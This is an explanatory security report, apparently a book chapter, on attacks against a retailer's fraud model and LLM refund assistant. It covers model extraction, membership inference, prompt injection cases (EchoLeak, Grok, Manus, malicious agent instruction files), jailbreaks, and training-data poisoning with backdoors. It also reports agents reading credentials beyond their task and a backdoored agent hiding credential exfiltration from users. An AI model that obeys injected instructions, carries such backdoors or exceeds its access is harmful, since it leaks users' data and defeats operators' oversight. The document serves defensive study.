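An attacker who copies the fraud model can practise on the copy without risking a declined payment. How many queries this takes depends on how much the model's owner reveals. If the checkout page displayed the exact score, four payments would be enough to copy the invented model:

| Test payment | Score shown | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| £100, domestic, known device | 16.8% | −1.6 |
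| £200, domestic, known device | 23.1% | −1.2 |
| £100, domestic, new device | 47.5% | −0.1 |
| £100, foreign, known device | 35.4% | −0.6 |

The extra £100 adds 0.4 to the logit, so each pound adds 0.004. A new device adds 1.5 and a foreign payment adds 1.0, which leaves −2 as the constant. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would hardly help the retailer, because the attacker would still estimate the weight per pound at about 0.0038.

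If the attacker sees only whether the retailer accepts or declines each payment, they have to search for the amount above which payments are declined, halving the possible range each time by trying its midpoint. Ten payments locate this threshold to the nearest pound between £0 and £1,000. It is £500 for a domestic payment from a known device, £250 for a foreign payment from a known device and £125 for a domestic payment from a new device. With these three amounts, found in about 30 payments, the attacker can predict every decision the model would make, but not its scores.

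Making thirty test payments could use up many stolen cards, because a bank may block a card after one suspicious attempt. A real fraud model would also take far more queries to copy, since it has many more inputs and a formula that is harder to work out. But a fraudster can succeed without copying the whole model, by finding one kind of payment that reliably passes.

The main defences are to return only the decision, to limit attempts per card, device and account, and to watch for customers whose payments look like a search for what the model will approve. Each of these also burdens honest customers. Someone who mistypes a card number three times gets locked out, and a customer whose payment the retailer wrongly declined gets no useful explanation. A company that sells scores to other businesses can't hide them.

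Stealing a model just to have a copy of it is often not worth the effort. Researchers copied a machine-translation service for one pair of languages by training their own model on its translations. Raff and colleagues point out that such products support over 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the work more than 5,000 times and might as well build a translator. Their closest example of real-world copying is from 2011, when Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results. Microsoft denied doing it in the way Google described, and there was little visible effect on Google's market share.

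This argument is weaker for a fraud model or a spam filter, because the attacker wants a copy to practise on and doesn't need it to be as good as the original. An attacker who steals the model's file gets an exact copy without querying the model, so query limits on the checkout page can't prevent this.

### Membership inference

Membership inference exploits models' tendency to fit their training records more closely than new ones. The attacker submits a complete record, or a good guess at one, and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models on records inside and outside their training data. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. The attack works better when the model returns detailed scores or has memorised much of its data. An attacker who sees only decisions can test how much the record must change before the decision flips, but this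 takes more queries.

Membership in the card-fraud model's training data reveals less than membership in a medical dataset. It shows only that someone once shopped with the retailer, which an attacker who holds the full payment record already knows. The retailer can reasonably rank this attack low.

The best-understood defence is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting unrelated to the size limit ε above. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was included can then become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure, which is 73% when ε is 1 and 52% when ε is 0.1.

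More randomness makes a model less accurate, especially on rare cases, because they are the hardest to hide. Raff and colleagues suggest merging rare categories into a single "other" category, which may make the model less useful. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have all used differential privacy, so the loss of accuracy is acceptable for some purposes. But fraud is itself rare, and obscuring unusual records could remove the ones a fraud model most needs. Hiding scores has fewer drawbacks for the retailer, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that differential privacy does.

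### Documented attacks

Some reported attacks on predictive models were crimes, and others were demonstrations by researchers. The phishing case below comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), and the other cases come from surveys that summarise earlier reports.

| Target | What the attackers did | Loss | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me, a face-verification service used by US state agencies | Wore masks or used deepfakes, photos and videos of other people to claim unemployment benefits | Not stated | ID.me found over 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020; Vassilev and colleagues do not say how many succeeded |
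| ID.me | A man in wigs verified fake driving licences | Part of a $2.5m fraud | US federal prosecutors' account |
| Face recognition at a Chinese government tax office | Used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass as other people and submit invoices | $77m | Raff and colleagues rely on a Wall Street Journal report |
| A commercial phishing detector | Blurred, cropped, altered or removed company logos and names | Not stated | Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages from the detector's logs, but can't be certain how the attackers made them |
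| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers added text from the product's list of trusted software to malicious files | None reported | Demonstration disclosed to the company |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Researchers trained a copy using data the filter left in emails, then fooled the original | None reported | Demonstration; other parts of the filter still worked |

All the losses in the table come from face-verification fraud, and the methods were crude. In the tax case, the face-matching model may have given the right answer, because the face on the screen did belong to the person named. The system failed to detect that this person was not present, so a more accurate face-matching model might not have helped. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would be far more secure but would require every taxpayer to visit an office.

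The model itself needs to be harder to fool when attackers can get their own copy, as in the Cylance case. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, so the company couldn't rely on secrecy or query limits, and robust training was reportedly part of its fix. The retailer runs its fraud model on its own servers, so it can use both secrecy and query limits.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

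Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use methods that take little effort, while research has concentrated on more demanding ones. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% considered only neural networks (the type of model behind most image recognition) and just 20% included experiments on real systems.

The main evidence comes from a phishing detector that marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022 and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Of those 100, 25 had unusual styling of the company's name, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had cropping. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none requires any calculation.

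The sample favours this conclusion because it includes only pages the detector was unsure about. A carefully optimised page would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would never reach an analyst or the researchers. The researchers also searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but victims may not notice a successful evasion. The researchers concede that nobody can tell for certain from a page whether its maker used gradients.

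The paper's argument is stronger on the obstacles attackers face. With help from a Facebook employee, it describes the company's four layers of spam defence, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual patterns of activity and, last, forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different days. Attack methods that need hundreds of reliable outputs from one model don't work well under these conditions.

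Counting only queries can be misleading, as a 2021 contest shows. Contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors that displayed their scores, and four teams succeeded with every page. The winners used 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team used 9,982, apparently because it automated the work. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what their rivals did. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12 with 608 queries. A criminal might well prefer the third- or fourth-placed team's method, even though both used more queries than the winners.

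Researchers still repeat the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can't normally query. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it adds little new evidence.

The counterargument is that attackers will favour easier methods only while those methods work. Raff and colleagues are sceptical about most of these attacks, but they expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part was building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable mark, not the optimisation. Building such a tool may be getting less expensive, since Anthropic's study of banned accounts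 found people using AI for technical work they lacked the skill to do themselves.

An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. This works much like a gradient attack, but with less guidance about where to look. So the lack of gradients in real attacks doesn't mean they will all be crude.

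Both sides of the argument imply that the retailer should stop split payments before it tries to stop attackers who calculate gradients. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that stopping a simple attacker is a necessary step towards stopping a sophisticated one who can make the same changes. Once split payments no longer work, the retailer should expect the fraudster to switch to the next easiest method, and should test that too.

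### When a more robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues offer a simple formula for deciding whether to accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is about anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having when

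> z < p × A

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Few robust models would be that accurate.

The answer changes a great deal if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, the acceptable loss in accuracy, by the same reasoning, is 10pA / (1 − p + 10p), or about 8.7 points, and a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would break even. This is why Raff and colleagues make an exception for banks, governments, and companies whose models other businesses build on.

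The formula leaves out the cost of training, and its assumption that every attack succeeds makes the robust model look better than it is. The formula also depends on p, which most organisations don't know. The retailer could estimate p by having staff investigate a random sample of payments, including ones the model accepted, but the estimate will be too low if the staff miss the same frauds as the model.

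## Attacks on language-model applications and agents

A dishonest customer can try to fool the refund assistant just by writing an email, which is easier than finding a payment that the card-fraud model scores low enough. If the assistant's model treats part of the email as an instruction, the customer can use the assistant's tools. This attack is called prompt injection, and OWASP ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications.

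### Why prompt injection is possible

A website can prevent SQL injection by sending its command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as data. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so a retailer's instructions and a customer's email reach it together. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, points out that any part of such a prompt can act as an instruction. Software can reject a date in the wrong format, but it can't screen emails this way because they have no fixed format.

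Developers label the parts of the text by source and train models to put the operator's instructions above a customer's. The model learns this only as a tendency, and the right wording can overcome it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance from its source. The refund assistant has a further difficulty, because its job is to act on what customers write. It should consider a request to refund a broken kettle but ignore a claim in the same email that a manager has already approved the refund, even though both are ordinary English from the same sender.

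### Who attacks and who suffers

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Who suffers | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the application | The organisation that runs it | A customer's email gets a refund that is not due |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone else, whose text the application reads | The user, the organisation or both | Text in an attached document puts a fraudulent link in the reply |
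| Jailbreak | The person using the application | Often people outside the conversation | A customer gets the assistant to write a threatening letter to a neighbour |

Specialists don't always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Reddy and Gujral give DAN, a role-play prompt that got ChatGPT past its content filters, as an example of prompt injection. Under the definitions used here, it was a jailbreak, because the users wanted the forbidden answers for themselves.

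The retailer needs to know who the attacker is before it responds. It can close the account of a customer who writes hostile emails. But if an honest customer forwards a document that someone else has tampered with, closing the account punishes the victim, and the attacker can try again through another customer.

### An injection traced through the refund assistant

Suppose a customer wants a refund for an £80 coffee machine that works perfectly, and hides instructions to the model in an email. The attack goes through five stages, and the retailer could stop it at most of them:

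1. The email reaches the mailbox. A filter could hold back text that resembles known attacks. The existing limit on emails from each sender slows down anyone who is trying one wording after another.
2. The retailer's software looks up the order and adds the email to the text for the model. It could strip out hidden text, or reduce the email to an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list.
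3. The model treats part of the email as an instruction. Only the provider's training of the model can prevent this.
4. The model requests an £80 refund. The refund tool could check facts that the customer didn't write, such as whether the order has already had a refund, or it could wait for a member of staff to approve the payment. The existing £100 limit lets this refund through.
5. The money leaves. A daily limit would cap the total loss if other customers copied the email.

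Indirect injection follows the same route when an outsider plants the instructions in a document that an honest customer forwards. If the tool can refund only the card used for the order, the outsider gains nothing from a refund and is more likely to want data. The retailer could send replies only to the address on the order, and remove links and images that might send data elsewhere.

Rewording an email can get it past a filter but not past a check in the refund tool. However, the tool can't verify that a coffee machine is broken, so a customer who lies may still get £80, as they might from a human member of staff.

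### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read its user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal this material by sending the user a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack worked. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search brought up the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot add an image to its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything.

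Three of Microsoft's controls should have prevented this. A classifier screened emails for prompt injection, but the researchers phrased their instructions as a routine request to the human recipient. A filter removed links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch pages from any site on request. Each control blocked a particular form of attack, but none kept an outsider's email apart from the confidential files.

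Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak was therefore a researchers' demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

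*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024. Exploiting it also began with an email and ended with stolen inbox data, but the victim had to click a link. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers could have missed it.

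### Cases from 2026

Researchers are still finding new attacks on AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that broke agents within ten days that July. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described a demonstration against the AI assistant Grok. Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa put encrypted instructions on a web page, together with the key. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to an address that an attacker could control. Filters that scan text before the model reads it are likely to miss such instructions because they don't decrypt them. The attack exploited Grok's access to the user's chats and its ability to contact outside addresses. It still worked when the report came out, about two months after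 the developer had learned of it.

The case most like the refund assistant involves Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their email. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code to a connected account, and Manus ran the code on its own server, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus warned the owner about the email only after the code had run. This was also a demonstration, and a patch has since fixed the flaw.

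At least one case appears to have been a real attack. Coding agents look for an instruction file in their working folder, and the security company Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told the agent to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and later reproduced it on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It guesses that a compromised website put the file there. There is nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow such files. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports the company's advice to keep agents out of that folder and leave approval steps switched on.

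The evidence for that attack is one company's account, so it gives little indication of how common such attacks are. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for indirect injection, so these attacks may well become more common.

### Excessive agency and leaks without an attacker

An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act alone than its job needs. Prompt injection gives an attacker control of the agent, and the agent's permissions determine how much harm the attacker can do. If the refund assistant's database account can read every order, one hostile email could expose any customer's history. Restricting the account to orders that match the sender's address would limit the exposure to the sender's own purchases.

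Excessive agency can cause harm even without an attacker. The security company NordLayer reported an incident in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The assistant needed one access token from a configuration file, but the file also contained passwords for live systems. In ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant instead collected every password and key in the computer's environment settings. According to TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, NordLayer's expert said that engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. Keeping the token in a separate file would have prevented most of the leak.

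The operator's instructions can leak as well. If the refund assistant's instructions list the reasons that qualify for an automatic refund, a customer who gets the model to repeat those instructions knows what to claim. The retailer should write the instructions assuming that customers will eventually read them, and should keep passwords out of them.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so an attacker can cost the retailer money without stealing anything. Suppose an email with a huge attachment costs 100 times as much to process as an ordinary one. At the assistant's usual volume, 200 of these a month would double the bill. A limit on emails per sender might not catch them, especially if each came from a different address.

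*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, recommends rate limits on both incoming requests and the agent's own calls to outside services. It also recommends a circuit breaker, which stops an agent from wasting tokens on a provider that isn't working properly. For the refund assistant, a cap on the length of each email would help most. A cap on daily spending would protect the budget, but an attacker who deliberately reached it would shut down the service for everyone else.

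### Training and filters

A provider can train its model on examples of prompt injection so that it learns to ignore them, but more examples don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small language model, across 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. Attackers hijacked up to 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% for the other.

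Those percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen the 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. A provider's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the provider also says how many techniques those attacks covered.

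The PIPETTE method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. When nobody was attacking, the trained agent completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%.

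Filters can disrupt the agent's work more. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the agent needed. In one test on Qwen3-4B, it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. False alarms would matter more to the retailer, since most of its emails are legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of those would hold up about 200 customers a month.

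Some safeguards greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards barely lowered the rate, so a buyer should ask how much a safeguard reduced successful attacks in testing, not just whether the provider has one.

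### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to build the application so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input can't trigger any action with damaging side effects, even if it fools the model. This is the guiding principle of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The approach makes agents less flexible. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it proposes more limited agents.

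CaMeL applies the idea through a layer of software around the model. The agent writes its planned tool calls as a program in a restricted version of Python, and the software checks each call against rules about where its data came from. For example, it might let the agent email a document to a colleague but refuse if the recipient's address came from a web page. An ordinary sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, is less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox lets an agent send email at all, an injected instruction can still make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

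CaMeL requires no change to the model, which suits a company that buys its model from a provider. But someone has to write the rules, and a bad rule will either block useful work or let an attack through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data can go.

The refund assistant is harder to protect than an office assistant, because its user may be the attacker. A plan based on the customer's email would be no safer than the email. The retailer therefore has to set the plan in advance. The model would read the email and return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and ordinary code would decide on the refund. Hostile instructions could then change the reason from "changed my mind" to "arrived broken", which a customer can already do by lying. The assistant would be less helpful, though,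 to a customer whose problem wasn't on the list.

### Limits on what an agent can combine

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test of a design. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these three capabilities blocks this attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

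- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. This rule fits the refund assistant better than the trifecta does, because a wrongful refund loses money even if no private data leaves the company. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", but two can still be dangerous together. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it acts on a stranger's instructions.

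The refund assistant has all three properties. It has to read emails, and it could answer very few of them without order records. The retailer could take away its power to act, so that it only drafted replies and proposed refunds. Checking 20,000 drafts a month at one minute each would take about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Checking only the refunds would take less time, but the unchecked replies could still contain a fraudulent link.

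Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because someone who sees hundreds of genuine refunds may stop reading them closely. The approver needs to see the order record as well as the assistant's summary, because the attacker may have influenced the summary. Approval also has to come before the action, unlike the warning from Manus. Meanwhile, coding agents are moving towards asking for approval less often. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode, which reduces these requests, the default on several of its plans.

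Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and it usually takes less work than approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. For the refund assistant, the retailer's software could pass on one customer's order at a time, and the refund tool could refuse a second refund on the same order. Both take a few days of ordinary programming and don't make answering an email any slower.

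### How far to rely on the model's resistance

Published figures for injection resistance improved quickly in 2026. The table combines results from four reports. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that Anthropic released with the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cover other Claude models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests by Gray Swan, a security company that compares models from different developers.

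| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
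| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to injection improved more over the previous model than any other area of agent safety. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 listed similar or better results on every injection test it covered. Other developers have published less. According to VentureBeat, in spring 2026 OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google gave none for injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*,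 attributes newer figures of 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection to OpenAI. If these figures are correct, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 0.01% for direct attacks.

One reason to design as if the model will be fooled is that attackers can retry. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so repeated attempts helped less on some tasks than this simple calculation suggests. Success rates also depend heavily on the setting, as the results for Opus 4.6 show, and no published test covers a refund assistant with this retailer's instructions and tools.

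Test attacks may also be weaker than the ones a determined attacker would find. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which attackers beat only 2.5% of the time in Gray Swan's tests. Both PromptArmor and the model developers have a commercial interest in their own results. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

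Model-level resistance matters because system design leaves gaps. The refund tool can't check whether a reply is misleading, and a general-purpose agent needs more freedom than a fixed plan allows. Resistance also varies enough between models to affect which one a company should buy. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Nemotron about 40 times as often as against Gemini 4 Argon. Dishonest customers would probably succeed against a model as weak as Nemotron in one evening, whereas a more resistant model might make most of them give up.

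The retailer's loss depends on how many attacks succeed and how much money each can take. The provider's training reduces the number that succeed, but attackers can raise it again by finding and sharing a better wording, and the provider can change the model without asking the retailer. Only the retailer controls how much each attack can take, through the limits it sets on the refund tool. It should choose a resistant model, but set those limits as though the model had no resistance.

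## Attacks through training data, model files and suppliers

A fraudster who can't get past the current card-fraud model may be able to influence the next version. Attackers can change the data a model learns from, the file that stores it, or the software that runs beside it. These attacks often take more patience than emailing the refund assistant, but one success can affect every later decision the model makes, and an attack on a supplier can reach thousands of organisations at once.

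### Routes into the system

| Route | What an attacker can do | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Add records that teach a false pattern, or get records labelled wrongly | A fraudster makes purchases that the fraud model will learn to trust |
| Scraped web data | Publish pages that a model developer will collect | The refund assistant's provider trains on a poisoned page |
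| User feedback | Rate bad answers highly | Customers praise replies that granted refunds too easily, and the retailer adjusts the assistant to match |
| Documents held for retrieval | Add or edit material that an application looks up | A false returns policy gets into the help articles |
| Pretrained weights | Publish a model with a backdoor in it | A data scientist downloads the model to interpret delivery notes |
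| Model files | Hide a program that runs when someone loads the file | The download steals the data scientist's passwords |
| Software packages | Release a malicious version of a library | The fraud model's server installs it as a routine update |
| Tools and plug-ins | Change an add-on that an agent or programmer uses | A developer's coding assistant deletes files |

Some of these routes are cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. LAION-400M is a public list of web addresses for about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images. An attacker can buy a lapsed web address on the list and put a new picture in place of the one the compilers checked.

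Documents planted in a retrieval database can change a model's answers without any training. The same survey cites an attack that succeeded over 90% of the time with five planted documents per targeted question. Such documents can mislead a model with false claims even if it ignores any instructions hidden in them.

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code, even if nobody ever uses the model. Many older files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, and they can include any command. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of them, but converting a file to safetensors preserves any backdoor in the weights.

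### Poisoning the card-fraud model

The fraud model's labels come from chargebacks. A chargeback is a payment that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. The retailer labels a payment fraudulent if a chargeback follows and genuine if none does. Several people could shift those labels:

- A fraudster can make undisputed purchases with their own cards, or steal from people who rarely check their statements.
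- A customer can dispute a purchase they really made. Enough false disputes from one district could lead the model to decline honest people who live there.
- An employee who can edit the labels doesn't need to buy anything.
- An intruder at the company that supplies the chargeback data could change a large share of the labels at once.

A fraudster could use the first of these methods to create a backdoor:

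1. The fraudster chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the delivery note.
2. They make small purchases with their own cards and put the phrase in each note.
3. Nobody disputes these payments, so the retailer labels them genuine.
4. The retailer retrains the model, which learns to associate the phrase with genuine payments.
5. The fraudster adds the phrase to payments on stolen cards.

The number of purchases this takes depends on how many existing records resemble the trigger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the training data holds a million payments, of which 20 contain a similar phrase and 15 of those were fraudulent. A model that simply learned the rate of fraud for that phrase would score a new payment containing it at 75%, so the retailer would decline the payment. If the fraudster added 11 undisputed purchases with the phrase, about 0.001% of the data, the rate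 would fall to 15 in 31, or 48%, which is below the retailer's 50% threshold. For a common pattern with 20,000 payments, 15,000 of them fraudulent, the fraudster would need more than 10,000 purchases.

A real model would also use the amount, the device and many other features, and might ignore any pattern with fewer than, say, 100 records. The fraudster might therefore need many more than 11 purchases. Even so, the retailer can't dismiss the threat just because no customer controls a large share of its data.

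At £20 each, the 11 purchases would cost £220, or less if the fraudster returned the goods. If the backdoor then let through an extra £900 of fraud a month, the annual loss would rise from £200,000 to £210,800, an increase the retailer could easily mistake for normal variation. But the victims would dispute those payments, so the next retraining would include records that link the phrase to fraud. The fraudster would have to keep making genuine purchases to maintain the backdoor.

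### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The retailer's staff test the model on payments they held back from the same records. Almost none of these contain the trigger, so the backdoor barely affects the result. If the staff hold back a random tenth of the data, about one of the fraudster's 11 purchases will be in the test. The test will count accepting that purchase as correct, because the label says it was genuine.

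Testers can miss a backdoor in an agent even when they trigger it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose backdoor is triggered by a system date in 2026. The agent then makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials, but gives the user the same reply as it would without the trigger. Testers would have seen nothing wrong in 2025, and in 2026 they would have to check the log of tool calls to notice the backdoor.

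### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

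The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each set-up three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers tested the models on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much more random the output became with the trigger.

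The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

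Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, which the researchers didn't have to do. The study covered only language models, so it doesn't show how many purchases would poison the retailer's fraud model.

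### Follow-up studies in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later stages of training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The attacker wouldn't have to plant this trigger, because such a path could already exist on the victim's computer.

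The backdoor survived, and for 92.7% of test requests the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. On standard ability tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model of the same size 58.3%, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations, which succeeded on only 3.2% of requests. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out.

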